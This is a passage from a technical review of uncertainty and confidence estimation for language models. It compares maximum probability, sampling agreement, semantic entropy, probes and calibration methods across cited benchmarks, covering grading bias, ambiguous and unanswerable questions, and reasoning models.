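A trained detector can exploit such patterns. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses this as a test. If no separately trained predictor can forecast a model's errors better than the model's own confidence does, the confidence ranking can't be improved much. Probes trained and tested on the same benchmark often forecast errors better, so the maximum probabilities of chat models are not optimal. Chow's rule explains why maximum probability is a good default, but not why detectors lose their advantage on new questions. They lose it because the patterns they learned no longer hold.

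Chow's rule also assumes that one of the options is right. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) constructs cases with unfamiliar inputs in which the rule accepts everything the optimal strategy would reject, or the reverse. A faulty exam question has a similar effect. Suppose a question has a 50% chance of having no right option, and its top option has a 90% chance of being right if there is one. The top option then has only a 45% chance of being right overall. Maximum probability still ranks this question above a sound one with a maximum of 60%, although the sound question is safer to answer.

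Some errors may be impossible for any score to detect. Rabanser and Papernot measured how far maximum probability fell short of a perfect ranking, using the area between the actual and ideal accuracy-coverage curves. They sorted the MMLU questions by how well people and language models agreed on them. For the chat model Gemma 3 4B, the area was 0.107 on all the questions, 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. They attribute the difference to questions without a clear answer. The noisiest quarter probably also contains questions that are clear but hard, so a better score might still reduce the area there.

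### Calibration often leaves the ranking unchanged

A correction $f$ is strictly increasing if a higher confidence always gets a higher corrected value:

$$c_1 > c_2 \iff f(c_1) > f(c_2)$$

AUROC depends only on which answer in each pair has the higher confidence. A correction such as Platt scaling with a positive slope preserves that order, so it can't change AUROC or which questions the system answers at each level of coverage. It can reduce a calibration error of 0.3 to almost zero without preventing any errors at a given coverage.

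Rabanser and Papernot saw nearly the same result with temperature scaling, which lowered the ECE of Gemma 3 4B on ARC-Challenge and MMLU but did not bring the ranking closer to perfect. Combining five fine-tuned copies of the model improved both calibration and ranking. The copies' predictions can differ, which provides information that one model's confidence lacks, but this requires running five models.

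Temperature scaling is not strictly increasing when there are more than two options, so it can reorder questions. If the confidences of two questions cross at a temperature of 1.5, the questions are in the opposite order from there up to the next crossing, if there is one. Rabanser and Papernot argue that reordering rarely matters because two confidences can be equal only at isolated temperatures, but this does not establish how often questions are reordered, which has to be measured.

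On images, such reordering can make a large difference. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) compared more than 20 adjustable ways of computing confidence from the logits of 84 classifiers trained on ImageNet photos. After adjustment, even classifiers whose confidence scores had ranked their answers very poorly did about as well as others of similar accuracy. How well a classifier answered selectively then depended almost entirely on its accuracy, so a more accurate classifier would have helped more than another confidence formula.

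It is unclear whether this applies to chat models, because the problem in the image classifiers was related to underconfidence. But the tests by Plaut and colleagues give one hint that it might. The maximum logit ranked SOLAR's answers better than maximum probability did, so part of the poor ranking came from the score's formula.

Two other kinds of correction change the ranking. Histogram binning creates ties, and Rabanser and Papernot advise against it for selective answering. Fitting a separate correction for each type of question can improve the overall order, even if each correction is strictly increasing. This is why Laya, the small classifier Khan and Misri tested, could answer far more questions at a similar error rate once each question type had its own threshold.

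### Sampling estimates a number the model has already computed

When the answer is a single letter, the model computes the probability of every option in one run. Sampling the letter repeatedly, at temperature 1 and with the same prompt, only estimates those probabilities. If the true probability is $p$, the share of $n$ samples with that letter has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

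For a probability of 0.9 and ten samples, this is about 0.095. Reducing it to 0.01 would take 900 samples.

An error of this size affects the ranking. Suppose the top option has a probability of 0.9 on one question and 0.8 on another. With ten samples each, the top option's share of the samples is higher on the first question only 62% of the time. The two shares tie 21% of the time, and the order is wrong 16% of the time. The estimates are also biased upward when the maximum probability is low. If four options are equally likely, the maximum probability is 0.25, but the most common letter in ten samples always has a share of at least 0.3.

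Once the option probabilities are known, the letters the model samples are random and add no information about whether the top option is right. No score based on the samples can therefore beat the best score based on the probabilities. A sample-based score could still beat maximum probability if maximum probability summarized the option probabilities poorly, but in tests by Vashurin and colleagues, sequence probability ranked first or second on MMLU.

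The argument fails if the repeated runs are not identical, because shuffling the options or rewording the question can reveal biases that don't show up in a single run. The argument also fails for free text, where the model never computes the total probability of all the wordings of an answer.

Matta and colleagues found a large benefit from sampling when they tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions with free-text answers. Agreement among 16 samples had an AUROC of 82.5%, compared with 59.6% for P(True) and 55.9% for confidence stated in words, which both rely on the model's own assessment of its answers. They did not test sequence probability, so the result doesn't show whether sampling would beat the simple score.

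More samples also improved calibration. Across six models, the root-mean-square calibration error, a relative of ECE that gives large gaps more weight, fell from 0.436 with four samples to 0.339 with 16. Part of this may be simple arithmetic. Each answer counts towards its own share, so an answer with probability $p$ gets an average share of

$$\frac{1 + (n-1)p}{n}$$

For an answer with a probability of 0.1, this is 0.33 with four samples and 0.16 with 16, so small samples make unlikely answers look much too certain.

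### Random grading errors

To compare confidence scores on free text, researchers also have to decide which answers are right. They usually use programs that compare words or meanings with a reference answer, or language models as judges, and all of these graders make mistakes.

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for random mistakes. If the grader reverses each verdict with probability $p$, whatever the confidence, the measured AUROC is

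$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = (1 - 2p) \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} + p$$

With 10% of verdicts reversed, a true AUROC of 80% becomes 74%, and 76% becomes 70.8%. The better method still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 4 points to 3.2.

This formula is exact when half of the answers are right. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) derives a more general formula, which gives a larger loss for accurate models. If 80% of the answers are right, the same grader lowers an AUROC of 80% to 70%, because many of the answers it marks as wrong are really right. Random grading mistakes therefore make all methods look more alike, especially for strong models.

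Verdicts from a language-model judge can also change with the prompt, the choice of judge or the random sample. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with a single judge, the standard deviation of a measured AUROC could reach 4 percentage points, a margin of about 8 points either way, which is enough to hide most of the differences between simple scores and sampling methods on short answers. Averaging over four different judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten judges helped little further.

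### Answer length can favour one method

Grading errors do more damage when they are related to the confidence score. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris". ROUGE-L F1, a common word-overlap measure, combines the share of the model's words that match the reference (one in six) with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer (all of them). The result is 0.29, which is below the usual cutoff of 0.5, so the answer counts as wrong.

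Sequence probability also tends to be lower for longer answers. If the grader wrongly marks a correct full-sentence answer as an error, a low probability counts as detecting that error. Santilli and colleagues prove that any bias shared by the confidence score and the grader distorts the AUROC in this way, and that more data does not remove the distortion.

One study compared eight confidence methods using four chat models of about 7 billion parameters, four question-answering datasets and seven graders. The models had to answer in one brief sentence. Changing only the grader changed the ranking of the methods. Answer length alone was a competitive confidence score under graders that compare words or meanings, but it ranked last under language-model judges.

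Santilli and colleagues had four people check each of 450 answers to find out which graders to trust. The two language-model judges that best matched the human verdicts were Qwen2.5 72B with a grading prompt and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to compare texts. Both produced similar verdicts for short and long answers. Judges can have other biases, such as a bias toward a certain writing style, and using the same model as both judge and confidence estimator could create a new shared bias.

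Length bias may therefore have made sequence probability look better than it is. Santilli and colleagues suspect this happened in a 2023 LM-Polygraph study. It is less likely to explain the later results in favour of sequence probability, because Vashurin and colleagues used AlignScore and Aichberger and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B as a judge.

### Choosing a favourable grader

Ielanskyi and colleagues also tested how much a researcher could improve a method's apparent performance by choosing the grader. They compared 14 methods on question answering and counted how often each ranked in the top three. The table compares the counts under an average over several language-model judges with those under the most favourable grader for each method.

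| Method | In top three, average of judges | In top three, most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 38% | 69% |
| Least likely token | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56% | 67% |
| P(True) | 25% | 38% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |

The three methods that gained most were all simple scores from the token probabilities of one answer. When the judges' verdicts were averaged, length-normalised semantic entropy reached the top three more often than sequence probability did. This counts against sequence probability, which *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* had argued for, and the result comes from a group that includes all three researchers behind that paper.

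Answer length ranked last in the tests by Santilli and colleagues, but it still reached the top three in 31% of cases when judges graded the answers. Long answers may therefore really be wrong more often on some datasets, and a method that uses length is not necessarily exploiting a grading error.

Tasks that a program can check avoid grading errors. Ielanskyi and colleagues used coding problems with automatic tests and writing tasks with exact requirements, such as a fixed number of words. They combined the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, treating each comparison of two methods on one model and dataset as a game. Simple methods were often competitive, especially outside question answering, and sequence probability did well on code. Grading errors can't explain these results. The code results also show that sequence probability can work on long outputs. It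 may work on code because code leaves less freedom of wording than a summary does.

The choice of measure can mislead even when no grader is involved. Matta and colleagues tested whether confidence scores obey the laws of probability. Under those laws, a model should be no more confident about a two-step question than about the second step alone when the prompt supplies the answer to the first. Agreement among 16 samples broke this rule on 31.0% of questions, while stated confidence broke it on only 4.9%. But stated confidence was nearly always close to 1, which left little room for violations, and it was almost useless for detecting errors on SimpleQA.

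Some of the 31.0% is probably sampling noise, because a share estimated from 16 samples has a standard error of up to 0.125. Matta and colleagues reject this explanation because they found that another kind of inconsistency increased with more samples. That inconsistency was between the confidences for differently worded versions of the same question, so this finding does not rule out noise in the two-step comparison.

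### The same pattern in image classifiers

Image classifiers are a useful comparison because they choose from a fixed list of labels, so nobody has to grade free text. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared maximum probability with methods from several research fields that had rarely been tested against each other. It used six image datasets and both familiar and altered test images.

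The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, multiplied by 1,000, for convolutional networks, an older type of image classifier. ConfidNet is an extra network trained to predict the probability of the true class. The dropout method is Monte Carlo dropout, which Varshney and colleagues also tested, here with 50 runs. The shifted images were new kinds of cases for iWildCam, slides from another hospital for CAMELYON, and artificially corrupted photos for CIFAR-100.

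| Score (lower is better) | Wildlife photos (iWildCam): familiar, shifted | Tissue slides (CAMELYON): familiar, shifted | CIFAR-100: familiar, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 62.3, 69.5 | 10.1, 143 | 70.2, 289 |
| Entropy | 62.7, 69.9 | 10.1, 143 | 77.0, 308 |
| Maximum probability with dropout | 52.6, 65.9 | 6.9, 151 | 67.0, 269 |
| ConfidNet | 143, 144 | 5.0, 132 | 72.7, 290 |

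Entropy never beat maximum probability in this table, and Jaeger and colleagues found no general advantage for it across all their tests. ConfidNet was clearly better on tissue slides but much worse on wildlife photos. Another trained method, DeepGamblers, scored 4.1 on familiar tissue slides but 218 on slides from another hospital. These reversals resemble the failures of probes on new benchmarks.

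Jaeger and colleagues conclude that none of the published methods beat the simple baseline across a realistic range of conditions. However, that baseline includes a dropout version, which needs 50 runs per image. With a single run, maximum probability was often close to the best score but not always the best.

The dropout results also show that which method is better can depend on the measure. ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but dropout made the classifier itself more accurate. The risk-coverage area reflects both effects, and by that measure dropout was better on familiar images from both datasets.

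Rounding can make maximum probability look like a worse score than it is. Computers usually store probabilities with 32 bits, which rounds values extremely close to 1 to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. Jaeger and colleagues found that this affected 82% of the CIFAR-10 images for a vision transformer, a more accurate type of classifier. The AUROC rose from 85.9% with 32 bits to 94.9% with 64. They recommend using 64 bits or applying a temperature before the softmax. Overconfident chat models could have the same problem, but the study tested only image classifiers.

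The main exception was images from classes the classifier had never seen. When the CIFAR-100 test included photos of new classes from the TinyImageNet dataset, the area was 321 for maximum probability and 270 for the maximum logit. The overall size of the logits can help to identify an unfamiliar image, but the softmax discards it and keeps only the differences between logits. The highest probability therefore can't show that none of the classifier's labels is right for the image.

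## When are models wrong with high confidence?

Models tend to be wrong with high confidence on unfamiliar subjects, on questions where they repeat the same wrong answer, and on questions that have no right answer. They can also be right with low confidence when a question has several right answers.

Labelled questions can fix some of these failures but not others. Let $a(s)$ be the model's accuracy on questions with score $s$. If a system selects questions by their scores alone, its risk is an average of the error rates $1 - a(s)$ at the scores it accepts, so

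$$\text{risk} \geq 1 - \max_s a(s)$$

If the model is right 80% of the time at its best score, no threshold can bring the error rate below 20%. More labels would make the estimate of that accuracy more precise but wouldn't change the accuracy itself. Labels do help when accuracy at the same score differs between groups of questions that the system can tell apart, because each group can then have its own threshold. Otherwise, getting the error rate below 20% requires a different signal.

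### Unfamiliar subjects

The classic demonstration, now mainly of historical interest, is *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020). Kamath, Jia and Liang trained BERT to mark answers in the Wikipedia passages of SQuAD, then tested it on equal mixtures of SQuAD and one of five other datasets, such as questions about news articles. BERT was right on 81% of the SQuAD questions but only 18% to 48% of the others. Its maximum probability was lower on the unfamiliar questions, but not by enough to reflect the drop in accuracy. At a maximum probability of 0.6, BERT was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% on the other datasets.

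A single threshold can't separate the two kinds of question when their confidence scores are the same. With 100 questions of each kind at a confidence of 0.6, a system that accepts them all gets 125 of 200 right, or 62.5%. With a slightly higher threshold, the system rejects them all, including the familiar questions, which it could have answered with 80% accuracy.

Kamath and colleagues assumed that developers can't collect labels for the unfamiliar questions in advance, but do have labels from another unfamiliar dataset. They trained a random-forest calibrator on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from that other dataset, a design that Varshney and colleagues later tested more widely. The calibrator's inputs were passage length, answer length and the five highest probabilities. The table shows the share of questions each system could answer at a given accuracy, averaged over 20 combinations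 of datasets.

| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Maximum probability, with BERT also trained on the other dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the other dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Average probability over 30 dropout runs | 57.5% | 29.6% |
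| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The calibrator raised coverage at 80% accuracy by 7.8 percentage points, but 5.4 of those points came from SQuAD labels alone. Dropout did slightly better with 30 times the computation. Passage length was an important input, and without it the calibrator's coverage fell to 51.7%. The datasets differ greatly in passage length, so the calibrator had probably learned in part to use length to recognise the dataset. That clue is missing when a chatbot gets a question without a passage.

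The calibrator had almost no advantage when the questions were all familiar or all unfamiliar, so the problem was the mixture of the two. Labels from the new subject can largely solve it. In a separate test, Kamath and colleagues trained BERT on labelled questions from the test dataset, and its maximum probability then worked better than the calibrator.

In a sample of 100 TriviaQA answers counted as confident errors, 62 were acceptable but did not exactly match the reference.

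### The same wrong answer every time

As van Buuren found with GPT-4o mini, a model can repeat the same wrong answer in every sample. If a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.95, ten samples will all give that answer about 60% of the time. When they do, the semantic entropy is zero, the same as for a fact the model has learned correctly.

No threshold on semantic entropy can separate right answers from wrong ones when both have zero entropy. If only 80% of the zero-entropy answers are right, a clinic that tolerates at most 10% errors can't use semantic entropy to find a more accurate group among them. Taking more samples helps only if the wrong answers are less consistent than the right ones.

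In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found wrong answers with low entropy in small models (3 to 8 billion parameters). They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions without the answer options). This was clearest for Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, where many right and wrong answers had zero entropy. A correctness probe gave these answers a wide range of scores, and the wrong ones often scored worse.

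The probe read the model's hidden state at the end of the question, before the model wrote anything. Phillips and colleagues also combined the probe with semantic entropy in a small classifier with two inputs. These are the AUROCs on TriviaQA:

| Model | Average log-probability | Semantic entropy | Probe | Semantic entropy and probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66.4% | 88.4% | 81.3% | 86.3% |
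| Qwen3 4B | 63.2% | 84.4% | 88.8% | 91.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50.4% | 75.2% | 75.2% | 78.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 78.3% | 82.3% | 75.0% | 79.6% |

Semantic entropy was better than the probe for Llama and Ministral, and the probe was better for Qwen. Combining them helped Qwen and Gemma but gave Llama and Ministral a lower AUROC than semantic entropy alone.

AUROC gives little information about performance under strict error limits, so Phillips and colleagues also set thresholds for target error rates between 5% and 30% and measured the actual error rates on new questions. With Ministral on BioASQ, getting the error rate below 15% with the entropy-based scores meant withholding nearly every answer. Adding the probe lowered this 15% limit. The next table shows averages over the four models, calculated from the study's detailed results. The gap is the average difference between the target and actual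 error rates.

| Benchmark | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, with probe | Gap, semantic entropy | Gap, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 82.6% | 83.9% | 0.084 | 0.053 |
| BioASQ | 76.0% | 74.4% | 0.109 | 0.156 |
| MedicalQA | 70.2% | 69.1% | 0.411 | 0.494 |

Phillips and colleagues conclude that the combination generally improves on entropy, and that the clearest exception is semantic entropy on MedicalQA. They attribute this exception to the benchmark's difficulty, since the models answered only 17% to 23% of its questions correctly, which makes a probe hard to calibrate. But the averages for BioASQ also got worse, mainly because Qwen's gap rose from 0.197 to 0.389. The conclusion holds much better for the average log-probability, whose mean AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 65% to 81% with the probe. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so differences of a few points are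 uncertain. A probe can add information that the other scores miss for some models, but developers have to check whether it does so for theirs.

Models can also be confidently wrong about facts they have learned. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then asked them again in a different setting. One prompt imitated a child asking for help with a school project. Another described two students taking a test and contained spelling mistakes. For the questions the model now got wrong, they measured its certainty by the probability of the first answer token, that token's margin over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy.

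Between 10% and 40% of these errors had confidence scores above the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers. All three measures missed some of them. About 20% of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 for the base version of Mistral 7B, and at least 0.9 for the chat version.

For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the two prompts' sets of confident errors overlapped by 27%, compared with 4% for random sets of errors of the same size, so the confident errors were not just random noise. Asking each question in several ways could expose many of these errors, because the questions are, by design, ones the model answers correctly when asked plainly. It would not expose a false belief that the model states under every wording.

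*Semantic Energy* (2025) proposes another remedy: replacing the probabilities in semantic entropy with logits. Two questions can have the same probabilities but different logits, so this score can separate cases that semantic entropy treats as identical. Depending on the model, the extra information may or may not be related to correctness. In the multiple-choice tests by Plaut and colleagues, the maximum logit was usually worse than maximum probability at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

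### Questions with several right answers

Suppose a model asked to name a primary colour gives red, blue and yellow a probability of 0.32 each. Its maximum probability is only 0.32, although it will be right at least 96% of the time. A model that is unsure which of three years a battle took place in could produce exactly the same probabilities and be right at most 32% of the time. Neither maximum probability nor entropy can distinguish the two cases.

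Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, measured the effect with 12,000 questions that had one, two, four or six right answers. Many had the form "name one person who received this award between these years", so widening the range of years added right answers without changing the type of question. The results for Llama 3.1 70B were:

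| Right answers | Accuracy | Confidence from perplexity | Agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 77.6% | 51.3% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 76.4% | 48.9% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 73.0% | 40.2% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 71.0% | 35.9% |

Accuracy rose while both kinds of confidence fell. Agreement fell by 15.4 percentage points for the 70-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model knowing more of the right answers and therefore alternating between more of them.

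Mixing the four question types also worsened the ranking. Perplexity's AUROC fell from 80.9% on questions with one right answer to 73.8% on the full mixture, and agreement's AUROC fell from 80.2% to 75.3%.

Their remedy is to sample several answers and add up their sequence probabilities, instead of using only that of the most likely answer. In the colour example, the sum is at least 0.96 if all three colours appear in the sample. On the full mixture, the method had an AUROC of 76.7%, only 1.4 points above agreement, and on questions with one right answer it did about as well as the existing methods.

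However, the sum would also be 0.96 for the battle, where the model is mostly wrong. The method probably works because a model that hasn't learned an answer often spreads its probability over many candidates, few of which appear in the sample. It can't detect uncertainty between only two or three candidates.

Labels can help if the system recognises "name one" questions and gives them their own threshold or bins. But the scores may still not reliably rank right answers above wrong ones within that group. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of 539 questions, which GPT-5 wrote and people checked. The first version had one right answer, and the second asked for any one of several. The third left out essential information, so the only acceptable response was to ask for clarification. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio (0 is chance,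 1 is perfect), averaged over five chat models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B.

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Deg | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

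The second column contains only questions with several right answers, yet every score ranked the responses less well there than in the first column. Semantic entropy, which relies on sampling, did only slightly better than sequence probability, so sampling did not solve the problem.

### Ambiguous questions

When a question was ambiguous, the models in the study by Goloburda and colleagues almost never asked for clarification. They chose one interpretation and answered it, and their measured uncertainty was lower than when they got a clear question wrong. An uncertainty threshold that catches wrong answers to clear questions will therefore miss many ambiguous questions.

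Ambiguity does have some detectable effect on the answers. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), clarification reduced Llama 3 8B's uncertainty by 37% on questions that the researchers' method had labelled as ambiguous, and by 24% on questions it had labelled as gaps in knowledge. The two findings are compatible if ambiguous questions produce more uncertainty than clear questions a model can answer, but less than questions it gets wrong.

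On medical questions, the signal was too weak to be useful. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite clear medical questions as vague ones, for example by removing clinical details. They then tested, on four open models and three datasets, whether different scores could distinguish the two versions.

| Score | AUROC for telling vague from clear questions |
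|---|---|
| Likelihood of the answer | 48–64% |
| Mean token entropy | 32–60% |
| Semantic entropy | 45–62% |
| Asking the model | 44–83% |
| Probe on hidden states | 89–100% |

These figures measure how well the methods detect vague questions, not wrong answers, so they don't show that the simple scores fail to detect errors on medical questions. The probe's near-perfect results may also be misleading, because a language model had rewritten all the vague questions but none of the clear ones, and the probe may have learned to recognise that model's style. The probe did transfer to a dataset it had not seen, but the vague questions there came from the same rewriting process.

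Liu and colleagues also simulated a system that asks for clarification when the probe detects ambiguity. This raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on one dataset from 49% to 59%. But the test used only the vague version of each question, so always asking for clarification would have worked without a probe. A better test would also include clear questions and count unnecessary requests for clarification.

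### Unanswerable questions and false premises

Some questions have no right answer, or none in the supplied passage. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark with more than 35,000 such questions, reports that 20 leading models had trouble abstaining on questions of every type except those whose answers nobody knows.

In 2020, maximum probability was already a poor guide to whether a passage contained the answer to a question. Kamath and colleagues tested BERT on a version of SQuAD in which many passages don't contain the answer. They treated a question as unanswerable if BERT's confidence was below a threshold, and chose the threshold that gave the best results. This produced the right response 53.1% of the time with maximum probability and 54.0% with their trained calibrator. Always giving the most common response would have scored 48.9%. BERT assigned probabilities only to stretches of text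 in the passage, so the probabilities could not show that none of these was right. Image classifiers have the same problem with unfamiliar classes. The threshold was already the best available, so more labels would not have improved it.

Hidden states are more informative. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) subtracts the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones. It uses the layer and token position where adding this difference to the model's hidden states most increases the probability of replying "unanswerable". It then scores each new question by how far its hidden state points in that direction.

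With Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, the method reached F1 scores of 76% to 96% on four datasets. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions a detector catches with the share of its flagged questions that are in fact unanswerable. The scores here average that measure with the same one for answerable questions. An ordinary probe did slightly better on the dataset it was trained on, but on new datasets the share of unanswerable questions it caught fell by 30% on average, compared with 7% for the new method.

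The best threshold differed between datasets, and resetting it with labels from the new dataset improved the results. Labels can help because the score already separates the two kinds of question. Lavi and colleagues did not compare their method with token probabilities.

A similar signal exists for maths problems with missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models that were told to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. They did so on only 17% to 54% of the unsolvable problems. Yet by the end of the reasoning, probes on their hidden states could usually tell solvable from unsolvable problems with more than 80% accuracy.

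Some commercial models provide neither hidden states nor token probabilities. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested the on-device model that Apple provides to app developers. They could get only the model's stated confidence, which was about 99% whether the answer was right or wrong. On 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about things that don't exist, the model gave an invented answer with high stated confidence 69% of the time. Three other small models did so 7% to 26% of the time.

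Sampling several answers and abstaining when they disagreed reduced the rate of confident inventions from 75% to 3%. It also raised accuracy on answered questions from 43% to 83%, but required extra runs and led to more abstentions. This probably worked because the model invented something different each time. If so, its token probabilities may also have been low, and an app with access to them might have caught many of the inventions in a single run. Pandey and colleagues could not test this. Neither approach would catch a false premise that leads the model to the same invented answer every time.

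## Do the scores still work for models that reason before they answer?

The scores still carry some information, but they work less well than for short direct answers. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought first, and by the end that chain has usually determined the answer. The probability of the final answer can therefore be close to 1 even when the reasoning is unsound. Comparing the answers from several chains works much better but takes far more computation.

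### Why the final answer looks certain

Suppose a chain of thought ends with "so the total is 12". The model will then almost certainly write 12 as its final answer. The probability of that token measures how well the answer fits the chain, not how likely the chain is to be right.

For a question $x$, the probability of an answer $a$ before any reasoning is a sum over all the chains $r$ that the model might write:

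$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x) \, P(a \mid x, r)$$

Suppose 70% of the possible chains lead to 12 and 30% lead to 15. After each chain, the model gives that chain's conclusion a probability of 0.99 and the other number 0.01. The overall probability of 12 is then 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70, but the maximum probability at the final answer is 0.99 after every chain, including those that lead to 15. The model never computes this overall probability, so running it several times and counting the answers provides new information. When a model answers directly with a single letter, sampling only estimates a probability that the model has already computed.

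Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this effect implicit answer conditioning. They tested models that answer questions about images, with and without a prompt to reason first. In one example, a model answered "3 inches" with and without reasoning, when the right answer was 2. As its reasoning converged on the wrong answer, the model's confidence in that answer rose sharply and ended higher than it had been without reasoning.

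Scores based on the answer's token probabilities were often the best at ranking answers when models did not reason first. Reasoning made their rankings substantially worse, even where accuracy improved, while agreement among ten samples remained reliable. The decline was larger for a version of Qwen3-VL 8B that its developers had trained to reason. Averaging the log-probabilities of ten sampled answers did not solve the problem, because the average does not reflect whether the answers differ. In the example above, each of the ten answers would have a probability of 0.99, even though about three of them would be 15.

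Reasoning can still make selective answering safer. On two benchmarks that require a lot of reasoning, Welch and colleagues found that accepted wrong answers made up a smaller share of all questions, because reasoning had made the models more accurate.

### When the model settles on an answer

A model often settles on its answer long before its reasoning ends. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) measured the probability of the final answer after each reasoning step. For gpt-oss-20b on maths problems, this probability was mostly close to either its level before reasoning or its final level, so it must have jumped rather than risen gradually. Gemma 4 26B often reached its final answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

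*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) prompted five reasoning models for a trial answer after each reasoning step. Between 41% and 52% of their reasoning tokens came after the first trial answer that matched the final one. Using the first match may place the point of decision too early, since a trial answer can match by chance before the model's answer has stabilized.

An average over the whole chain therefore includes a long stretch in which the answer hardly changes. Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026), in *TERMINATOR*, found a sharp shift in token-level confidence where the final answer first appears. However, the shift was clear only when they aligned 3,200 chains at that point and averaged them, because other fluctuations hid it in a single chain. They instead trained a probe on hidden states to detect the point, and using it shortened the reasoning by 14% to 55% on average. The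 probe predicts whether the model has reached its final answer, not whether that answer is right.

### Whole response or final answer?

There are four main ways to get a confidence score from a reasoning model:

- Average the token probabilities over the whole response.
- Use only the tokens of the final answer.
- Find the stretch of the chain with the lowest confidence.
- Generate several chains and measure how often their answers agree.

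*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) compared all of these except the lowest-confidence stretch. It tested nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on maths and factual questions, in 36 combinations of model and benchmark. The first two scores in the table are geometric means of the token probabilities.

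| Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, whole response | 0.197 | 0.222 | 65.5% |
| Token probabilities, final answer only | 0.296 | 0.297 | 62.2% |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.268 | 0.281 | 63.5% |
| Correctness probe trained with labels | 0.051 | 0.147 | 73.2% |
| Agreement with 100 other responses | 0.090 | 0.125 | 83.6% |

Using only the final answer avoids thousands of irrelevant tokens, but it gave worse results than using the whole response. With only the final answer, the ECE and Brier score were almost identical. This would happen if nearly every answer had a probability close to 1, because both measures would then be close to the share of wrong answers. The ranking of answers by confidence would also depend on tiny differences near 1, which computers may round away, as Jaeger and colleagues found with image classifiers.

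Agreement had by far the best AUROC, even compared with a probe that used labels. This fits what Matta and colleagues found with a Qwen reasoning model. But generating a hundred extra responses to measure agreement can take hundreds of thousands of extra tokens for one question.

### Calibrating with a second response instead of labels

Zollo and colleagues also found a way to use agreement that needs only one response to each new question. They first generated two responses to each of 400 unlabelled questions and recorded whether the answers matched. If the typical token probability is about 0.95 on 100 of these questions, and the two answers match on 70 of them, a new answer with that token probability gets a confidence of about 0.70. This resembles binning, with agreement in place of correctness, but the method fits a rising curve instead of using separate bins.

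This correction reduced the ECE of the whole-response score from 0.197 to 0.069, lower than with ten-bin histogram binning on the same agreement data. It did not improve the ranking, and the AUROC was 64.7%. It also transferred poorly between the two maths benchmarks, where it gave an ECE of 0.140, compared with 0.101 for the uncorrected score. When a model repeats the same wrong answer, both agreement and the corrected confidence overstate its accuracy.

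Taking confidence from a base model, the approach behind DACA and BaseCal, worked less well here. Zollo and colleagues found that this confidence was poorly calibrated for these reasoning models.

### A benchmark of trained detectors

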